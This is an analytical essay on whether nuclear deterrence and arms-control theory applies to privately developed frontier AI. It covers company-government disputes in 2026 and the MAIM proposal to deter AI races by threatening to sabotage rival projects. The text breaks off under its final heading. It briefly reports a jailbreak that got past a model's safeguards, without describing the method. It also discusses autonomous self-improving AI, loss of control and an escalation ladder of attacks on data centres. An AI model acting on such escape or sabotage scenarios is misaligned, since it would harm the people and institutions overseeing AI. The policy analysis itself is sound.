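# Does nuclear-era deterrence and arms control theory apply to privately developed AI?

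## What did nuclear-era theory assume about who owns the weapons?

Deterrence theory and arms control theory are connected theories of how rival states can live with weapons that could destroy them. American strategists developed most of both between 1945 and the late 1960s, with nuclear weapons in mind. Deterrence means persuading an actor not to do something by making it expect that the act would fail or leave it worse off. Arms control means agreed limits on making, holding, testing or using weapons. Nonproliferation, which developed alongside them, covers efforts to keep a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors.

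Over the past decade, researchers and officials have applied these ideas to artificial intelligence, above all to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training and running a model take computing power, or compute, which engineers often count in arithmetic operations. Private companies build most frontier models, own the weights and sell access to the models. Nuclear strategists wrote about states that owned their bombs outright. Much of their theory depends on that ownership, though they seldom had reason to mention it.

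### Why researchers compare AI with the bomb

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to advise on AI. Some look at the early development of nuclear weapons, when scientists foresaw the bomb and a few tried to prevent it. Others deal with great-power rivalry, international institutions and treaties, or domestic safety regulation. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware while AI has uses across the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that companies do much of the AI research.

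Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the logic of mutual assured destruction into Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects involved. Nuclear history also supplies warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the wartime bomb programme and concluded that nobody should put off AI safety work in the hope of keeping a lead secret. Finally, the radical schemes of the 1940s, such as the failed Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, make it respectable to discuss equally radical ones now.

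Her most useful point is that working out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI teaches us something about AI. Her example is the long argument over an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. Most scholars who examined the idea advised against copying the agency directly, because software changes fast and inspectors cannot weigh it. We can learn a good deal from those reasons about what a workable regime would need.

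Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so her review can show how people use the nuclear comparison but hardly whether a different one would have served them better. Ownership appears chiefly in lists of differences, as "the dominant role of private industry versus early state control". She does not work out how that difference would affect a threat or a promise, which requires the theory in some detail.

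### What makes a threat work

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished using armed force to take or hold something, whatever the other side wants, from using the threat of pain to change what people choose to do. This kind of coercion works only if the victim has something to lose, knows what the coercer wants, and can escape the pain by complying. Schelling illustrated the difference with prisons. A state that wants to keep criminals off the streets measures success by how many it locks up, while a state that wants to frighten them measures success by how few it has to lock up.

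Deterrence takes two forms, which Yamashita discusses in connection with the American political scientist Glenn Snyder in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the actor afterwards, while deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. According to The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015), denial requires strong forces in or near the place where an attack is likely, and the attacker has to know what those forces can do. A tripwire, by contrast, is a force too small to stop an attack, placed in harm's way to set off retaliation.

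A threat requires both the means to do damage and a belief by others that those means would be used. In the chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling borrowed a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives. The chemist walks safely past the London police with nitroglycerin in his jacket and a hand on the ball that would set it off. By his own account, the explosive alone would not protect him, and he is safe because the police believe he would use it.

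A deterrent threat needs capability (the threatener can do the damage), credibility (the other side believes it would) and communication (the other side knows which act will bring the damage on). Schelling thought the hard part was conveying intentions. He wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. Extended deterrence is a state's threat to retaliate for an attack on someone other than itself. Such a threat is hard to believe because the state might prefer to stay out when the attack came. The remedy is a credible commitment, a promise or threat that others believe because breaking it would be impossible or would harm whoever made it. An army can make one by burning the bridge behind it so that it cannot retreat. A government can make one by stationing its own troops where they cannot avoid the fighting.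 Stationing them there is also a costly signal, an act too burdensome for an actor that lacked the intention it conveys.

Threats are useless against someone who cannot hear them, understand them or control himself. Schelling recalled that British and American diplomats tried in the early 1950s to warn Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister, that his stand against the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company might harm his country, but could not tell whether he understood. A threat also needs an assurance, because "One more step and I shoot" gives the target a choice only if he believes that stopping will save him.

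The threats described so far are meant to keep an actor from starting something. Schelling proposed the word "compellence" for threats meant to make an actor stop or undo something it is already doing. He explained the difference with cars. A driver who parks across a road can wait, leaving whoever comes along to decide whether to collide. A driver who threatens to ram a parked car to make it move has to go so fast that he can no longer stop, while leaving the other driver just enough time to get out of the way. Compellence therefore needs a deadline, and the threatener must often start doing the harm and continue until the target gives way. The demand is also vaguer ("Go back" doesn't specify how far), and the target has reason to fear that one concession will bring a second demand. Any government that wants a rival to halt a programme already under way faces these difficulties, even if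 it calls its policy deterrence.

A country cannot punish a nuclear attack if the attack destroys all its weapons. A second-strike force is one that can survive a first attack and retaliate. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the former White House official Nikita Lalwani called this ability the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence. The United States spreads its weapons over land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks. An attacker would have to find nearly all of a country's weapons at once, because a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, as Lalwani's co-author Sam Winter-Levy noted. An attacker that could not destroy every weapon could try to cut the networks that carry orders to the forces, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived.

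### Arms control and the nonproliferation bargain

Second-strike forces also connect deterrence to arms control. If each side could disarm the other by shooting first, each would have a reason to shoot in a crisis even if it wanted peace, because it might lose its forces by waiting. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Robert Jervis reviewed the field's founding texts as the Cold War was ending and judged that their central contribution was this concern with crisis stability. It follows that a state may be safer when its enemy's missiles are hard to destroy, an odd conclusion that the early writers rarely stated outright.

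In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin set out three aims for arms control that the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, calls canonical: avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of war if it comes. Disarmament is not one of the aims, though having fewer weapons may help achieve any of them. The aims rest on what Jervis calls the fundamental postulate of arms control, that hostile states almost always have important common interests in military policy. He adds that when one side is highly aggressive, good military policy and good arms control will often conflict.

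The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is a bargain between states with the bomb and states without it. Five countries had tested a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The treaty lets them keep their weapons for the time being but forbids them to pass any on or help others make them. Every other member promises not to build or acquire the bomb and accepts safeguards, which are accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons. In return, these members keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Only states can join, so a company that runs a reactor comes under the treaty through its government. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study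 Hatz reviews, argue that the agreement became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

### How the American state came to own the bomb

Private industry helped build nuclear weapons from the start. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, wanted the chemical company DuPont for the plutonium work because he thought no other firm could do it. According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a US Department of Energy history, the company had been labelled "merchants of death" after the First World War, and its leaders refused to profit from the Second. The contract covered DuPont's costs plus a fee of one dollar, protected it against losses and gave the government every patent that came out of the project. DuPont insisted on complete control of the work. In September 1945 it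 was already asking Groves to find a replacement, and it declined to stay on at the Hanford plutonium plant even after the Secretary of War pleaded with its president. DuPont was free to leave, but because the government owned the patents, it could not take the technology with it.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made state ownership a general rule, although its stated purposes included "strengthening free competition in private enterprise". It created an Atomic Energy Commission as the exclusive owner of every plant that could produce enough fissionable material, such as plutonium or enriched uranium, for a bomb within a reasonable time. Smaller research facilities could have other owners. The Commission also took title to the material, including any that a private laboratory might make later, and paid compensation for it. The act banned exports of fissionable material and revoked patents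 on inventions useful only for producing it or for using it in weapons. Nobody could make, transfer or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's authority, and the Commission could make weapons only with the President's consent, given at least once a year. Firms could still work in the government's plants under contract, with frequent government inspections.

Congress later loosened the monopoly for civilian uses. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to build and own power reactors under licence, though the government kept title to the fuel until 1964. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Lyndon Johnson (1964) said that compulsory federal ownership no longer suited a growing civilian industry, and that the government would keep the control it needed. The U.S. Code (2010) still makes the government the exclusive owner of facilities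 that produce nuclear material, except for small research facilities, licensed facilities and those of one named enrichment corporation.

Weapons stayed in government ownership, although private firms helped make them. DuPont returned in 1950 to build and run reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, where it stayed until 1989. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that it did so for another dollar, with the patents again going to the government. Today, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), contractors operate all eight of the main sites that design, make and maintain American warheads. An agency of the Energy Department oversees the sites, and the Defense Department operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines. An earlier survey, the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, describes the sites as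 "government-owned, contractor-operated". Firms usually run them under what federal purchasing rules call a management and operating contract. GAO, the audit office of Congress, cites a definition under which the firm runs a government-owned or government-controlled facility on the government's behalf. The other nuclear powers also kept their warheads in state hands.

### Five assumptions

Strategists of the 1950s and 1960s could take this arrangement for granted. Jervis says explicitly that the tradition behind arms control theory treats states as the main actors, ahead of bureaucracies, interest groups or transnational organisations. The narrower assumptions about ownership are mostly implicit in the theory's examples and in the law, and five of them bear on AI.

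**The state that decides also owns and commands the weapon.** An American president who threatened retaliation needed no supplier's agreement to carry it out. Command was never perfect, though. Jervis recounts that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, which convinced President Kennedy that the crisis was too dangerous to continue. But that officer was in a chain of command that Moscow could tighten. A company, by contrast, may be within its rights to refuse a government's request, as DuPont was when it left Hanford, and an AI company that leaves a contract keeps its model weights.

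**A threat reaches one decision-maker who can comply.** In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until it withdrew. De Gaulle depended on the supplies, understood the message and could order the troops out. Schelling also describes a case in which the people who suffered did not make the decision. The German raids of 1940 were pure violence to the people of London, but to Churchill they caused inefficiency, and a few casualties were not going to change his mind. Sabotage of a company's data centre might likewise ruin the firm but be only a nuisance to the government whose choice the saboteur wanted to change.

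**Nuclear-era theory assumed that weapons could be counted and told apart from civilian goods.** The Congressional Research Service reports that the American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and that the country produced 103.4 tonnes of plutonium during the Cold War. Those are a government's figures for its own arsenal, and a rival sees less. Bombs and power stations both use fissionable material, so Congress had to draw a line between them. In 1946 it did so partly by quantity, letting the Atomic Energy Commission distribute material for research but never enough for one applicant to build a weapon. It is hard to see an equivalent limit for AI model weights, because one copy is enough, copying leaves the original in place, and a bank and an army can use the same model. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell civilian from military use might also learn secrets unrelated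 to compliance. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues found no direct nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights.

Nuclear-era theory assumed that owners would hold their weapons, not sell them. Schelling wrote that the power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve", so a warhead serves its main purpose in storage, and its owner has no commercial reason to let others use it. The owner of a frontier model earns nothing by keeping it in storage. It wants many customers in many countries, and a nonproliferation policy might have to consider each of them. The nuclear trade that did exist was in reactors, fuel and know-how, so the reactor may well be a better precedent for a commercial model than the warhead.

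**Nuclear-era theory assumed that an attack on the weapon was an attack on the state.** A strike on American missile silos would hit the armed forces on home soil, and everyone would expect Washington to treat the loss as its own. Schelling thought the threat to retaliate for this kind of attack was credible even if unspoken. A company's data centre lies somewhere between his examples of California, which is home soil, and France, an ally that the United States has to convince rivals it would defend. The data centre may be at home or abroad, it may serve foreign customers as well as the army, and a government could reasonably answer its destruction with anything from a lawsuit to a missile strike. To deter such an attack, the government has to practise extended deterrence on behalf of a firm and persuade a rival that it would risk war over property it does not own.

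## Who controls frontier AI, and what can governments make its owners do?

A company's executives decide whether to train a frontier model, how to sell it and when to take it off the market. How a model is sold matters to governments because it determines who holds the model afterwards. Most customers send requests to servers that the company runs or rents, and the company can cut them off. Some government customers keep a copy on their own closed systems, where the company may be unable to monitor it or switch it off. Once an open-weight model has been released for anyone to download, neither its maker nor any state can recall it.

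Nuclear strategists could ignore such differences because the state that made a threat also owned and commanded the weapon. Four disputes between 2022 and 2026 tested that assumption.

### Anthropic withholds a model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not put on general sale. The model could find and exploit flaws that a program's own developers did not know about, and according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* it had already found thousands. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic let eleven outside partners use the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card, the technical account of a new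 model, without selling the model.

Anthropic decided on the restriction itself, without a government request, although it briefed senior American officials before outsiders got access. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that no regulator could have demanded the restriction and no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model without it. Laws in California and New York require developers to disclose what their models can do, but give officials no power to halt a release. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to reduce serious risks without specifying by how much.

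The claim that no government could have stopped a release held for about two months. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, its first model of this class for the general public, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It also launched Mythos 5 for a small group of approved users, with some of those safeguards lifted. Three days later Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's safeguards, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

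That same day Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model. "Export" here included giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even one of Anthropic's own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick said he was worried that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). Anthropic then shut off both models for every customer, including Americans, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* records. The Stimson Center attributes the shutdown to the difficulty of complying with a rule based on nationality. The Commerce Department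 withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic got its way in April, when nobody opposed it, but in June the government prevailed within hours. I think Just Security was still partly right about April, because the public was relying on a company's judgement. Even in June, officials acted only after the release, on a tip from another company.

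### The Pentagon tries to change Anthropic's terms

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of the dispute that followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

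On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. This was compellence in Schelling's sense, and it failed. The two threats may have weakened each other, since it is hard to argue that the military needs a product that is too dangerous for it to use.

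Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, US Central Command was using Claude in strikes on Iran for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

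Anthropic could not have prevented this. The court found it undisputed that the company cannot see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it is on the department's systems. The two restrictions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. In this respect, an installed copy of Claude is similar to a weapon in a government arsenal.

The resemblance ends when the government wants a better model, because an army can possess the current model and still depend on the company for the next one. Engineers cannot update Claude like ordinary software; Anthropic has to train a replacement, and in doing so it influences what the model will refuse to do. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

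Two courts then disagreed about how far the government could go. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She pointed out that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator had written to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." Officials had also kept discussing Mythos with a company they called a saboteur. Lin accepted that the department could choose its AI suppliers, but not that it could order its contractors to boycott Anthropic.

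Hegseth had also used a second statute, which only the federal appeals court in Washington could review. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one, allowing the department to keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions it considered necessary.

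*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, describes how the judges disagreed. The majority held that the statute covers what a supplier does, whatever its motive, so an open refusal can count as a risk. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. Under this ruling, a government can treat a supplier's contract terms as a security threat.

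On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the judges to agree because they have reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon was slow to remove Claude. In September it was still moving classified work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It stopped using Claude more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, found the administration "not entirely aligned" on the company.

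Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions on Claude that the department wanted removed, and it lost the department as a customer. Competition gave Hegseth alternatives. He told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break. General Groves had been in a weaker position in the 1940s because he thought only DuPont could do the plutonium work.

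### Microsoft, SpaceX and foreign armies

A government has less leverage over a foreign company that runs the service on its own equipment. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

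Microsoft ended the service against the wishes of Israel's military, but it could not stop the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre soon after the August story. Smith said the review had relied on Microsoft's business records and had not looked at the customer's data, so the company needed journalists to find out what its client was doing. Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

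The limits on Starlink had a more immediate military effect. Starlink is a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Ukrainian forces relied on it after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. That September Ukraine sent explosive sea drones against the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, where Starlink did not work. Ukrainian officials asked Musk to extend coverage, and he refused.

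Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) at first said that Musk had coverage switched off during the attack. After publication, Isaacson corrected this to say that the service had not been active there and that Musk had declined to turn it on. Musk said he refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He thus made a judgement about escalation that Schelling would have expected a president to make. Musk later said that he would have obeyed an order from the American president, but Ukraine could only make a request. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine, so part of the arrangement became an ordinary purchase by SpaceX's home government.

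These cases suggest that the old assumption fails more in some situations than in others. The Pentagon could fight with an installed copy of Claude while Pentagon leaders were denouncing the company that made it. Unit 8200 and the Ukrainian navy depended on servers and satellites that companies controlled day to day, and a private decision was enough to deny them service.

### What governments can do

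**Procurement** is a government's most ordinary lever. It can offer large contracts, set its terms and take its business elsewhere. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The supply-chain designation makes refusal more expensive, because it also affects firms that sell to the military and use the product in that work. Anthropic still refused, though it told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

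As written, the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government more power, because it lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. Hegseth threatened to use it and then chose the designation, so no court had to decide whether the government could use the act to force a company to drop its usage policy. It is even less clear that the government could use it to make a company train a new model to military requirements, because nobody can yet specify a model's judgement the way a steel order specifies a product that inspectors can measure.

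**Export licences** proved to be the government's fastest way to control an AI company. It can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, without passing a new law or issuing a general rule. It didn't publish the June order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted. The Stimson Center warns, however, that such measures can also be used to discipline a company that has quarrelled with the White House, and that foreign customers now know Washington can cut them off. Some may turn to Chinese models.

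**Review before release** is newer. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", through which federal agencies would examine some frontier models before public release, according to the Stimson Center. Each examination can last up to 30 days. Until Mythos, the administration had favoured leaving AI companies largely alone.

Congress has considered permanent powers in three main proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, allow the government to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force. The MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models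 to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside the companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Chinese companies have broader duties to their government. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to the police and security services. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must also complete a security assessment and file with regulators before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. No Chinese developer could easily fight an order in court as Anthropic did. But we can't tell from the laws how often officials make such demands or how well companies carry them out. Beijing also cannot recall a model once a Chinese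 company has published its weights, as DeepSeek did in January 2025.

### A chief executive is not a president with a launch code

An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares this sole authority with the position of people like Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions. She thinks the comparison is useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility. Most Americans tell pollsters that they dislike the president's sole authority, and members of Congress have proposed limits on first use. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide.

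Gibbons also explains where the comparison fails. A launch order could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, whereas a released model does its harm later, through large-scale misuse, so the outcome depends on many decisions that the chief executive doesn't make. She quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a tool that anyone can use and improve.

The events of 2026 show two more differences between nuclear weapons and AI. A model that runs on company servers can be withdrawn after release, as Fable 5 was when the government forced it off sale after three days, but a launched missile cannot be recalled. Amodei's decision to hold back Mythos also bound only Anthropic, whereas a president who decides against a launch decides for the whole American arsenal. In June, the Stimson Center cited researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the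 best closed ones by six to nine months, which would mean an open equivalent of Mythos within a year.

Chief executives therefore have less power than the comparison implies, at least over their companies' dealings with their home governments, but governments have less power over these companies than a commander-in-chief has over a military. A state may be able to stop a firm without being able to direct it. Stopping a firm takes only a legal order and some way to see whether the firm obeys, and a reluctant company can comply as well as a willing one. Directing a firm to build a particular model, or to remove a restriction it believes in, takes the skill and effort of its staff, and officials would struggle to tell deliberately poor work from an honest failure. This matters less for arms control, which mostly requires governments to stop things, than for a deterrent threat that depends on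 a company delivering its next model.

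## Can states deter one another from racing when companies do the building?

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. It sets out a plan to keep countries from ending up in war or catastrophe as they race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its central proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which the threat of sabotage would deter states from seeking AI dominance. The plan treats the United States and China as single actors that can decide, comply and retaliate, much as Schelling treated the nuclear powers. But in the United States, companies own most of the projects that a saboteur would attack.

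### What MAIM threatens

Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than its rivals could respond, perhaps including some that would disable their nuclear forces. Its rivals would not be reassured by promises to behave peacefully. If the state lost control of the system, they would be in danger too. They therefore have a reason to wreck the project whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong.

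The plan targets only one kind of AI development, an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and design their own successors. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs working this way at once. The fear is that this could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close.

A state that detected such a project would escalate in steps. It would start with espionage to learn what the rival was doing, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. Overt cyberattacks would come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival chances to back down. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, extends the list for a hypothetical Chinese campaign to the assassination of researchers and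 nuclear strikes, and thinks each step much less likely than the one before.

Several measures would keep this from accidentally turning into a war. Governments would tell one another which projects they would attack and how their responses would escalate. They would put data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that a rival might read as preparation for a breakout. They would also develop inspections, to avoid attacking data centres that only ran consumer chatbots. Companies would have to leave their most expensive property open to attack.

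### Prevention instead of retaliation

Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, using forces that can survive a first strike. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) threatens an attack on a rival's unfinished AI project, before the harm occurs. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. Everyone knows what a nuclear attack is, can see it coming and can tell who launched it. The victim's forces will probably survive, and their retaliation will almost certainly get through. Warheads do not escape their owners' control, and both sides understand all of this. AI development lacks, or may lack, each of these features. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of them are needed only for deterrence by retaliation.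 Sabotage can make a project fail even if nobody finds out who was responsible, and the expectation of failure can deter.

Anonymity protects a saboteur from reprisal, but it weakens deterrence because the target must know which act will bring the damage on. Engineers can't learn what the saboteur wants from an unexplained fault in a training run, and they may put the fault down to bad luck. If the saboteur explains what it wants, it gives up its protection against reprisal.

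MAIM also differs from mutual assured destruction in that it requires each side's AI projects to be easy to destroy, whereas crisis stability in the Cold War depended on missiles that were hard to destroy. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction, which rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. A state that lost its data centres would still have its nuclear weapons, so every step on the escalation ladder would carry the threat of nuclear retaliation.

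### How likely must sabotage be?

A state deciding whether to race must weigh the advantage of being first against the risks. RAND, an American research organisation, has published a mathematical model of this choice. A much simpler calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates, shows how much MAIM requires of a saboteur.

Suppose that a racer gains V if its project succeeds, loses L if a rival sabotages it, and gets zero if it holds back. Let p be the chance of successful sabotage. On average, racing is worth (1 − p)V − pL. A racer that cares only about the average will hold back when this is less than zero, which happens when:

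p > V / (V + L)

If a company would gain 100 from winning the race and lose 25 if its project were sabotaged, the chance of successful sabotage has to exceed 80% to deter it. If insurers or the state absorb part of the loss and reduce it to 10, the chance has to exceed about 91%. A cautious company would give up at a lower chance of sabotage, since the prospect of losing a huge investment may outweigh a favourable average.

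Other changes matter more. If a sabotaged project can restart and still win half the prize, the racer is left with 50 − 25 = 25. That is better than holding back, so even certain sabotage would not deter it. Holding back may also carry a loss, because a rival might win instead. A loss of 10 from holding back raises the first threshold from 80% to 88%, and with a loss of 25 no chance of sabotage is high enough to deter the racer. This is a form of Schelling's point about assurance, that the target has to believe stopping will keep it safe. Wider punishment lowers the threshold. If the attacker also did enough damage elsewhere to raise L to 300, a 25% chance would be enough.

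### Where to draw the line

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point at which a state would attack. A rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, and the threatening state must be able to explain the line clearly and see when the rival crosses it. The other four are that the threatening state is able to act, that it is willing to act, that the threatened harm outweighs the rival's gain, and that the rival takes both into account.

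Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion comes too late to serve as the line, because a rival might have very little time left once it began. An earlier line has other problems. A model that gets better at programming will probably get better at AI research too, whatever its developers intended. The developers cannot reliably predict how good it will be, and they can add abilities after the main training. Wildeford and Delaney call the result a "salami slicing problem", in which a country can approach superintelligence in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war.

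Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, leaving enough time to intervene. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. If talks don't make the limits clear, the first small acts of sabotage can.

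Deterring a race to build AI is harder than deterring an attack on a power grid. Everyone would notice a blackout, however vague the threat against causing one. No comparable event would show that AI systems had taken over most of a laboratory's research, and the other side would have to recognise this before any harm had occurred. It might also misjudge how its early sabotage would look to the victim, who could take it for theft or preparation for war.

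Abecassis also found a circularity in the plan. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to rely on espionage at first and verification to develop later. That could happen if the dangerous stage is years away, but it does little to help a state that suspects a recursion is already under way.

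### Would sabotage work, and would anyone dare?

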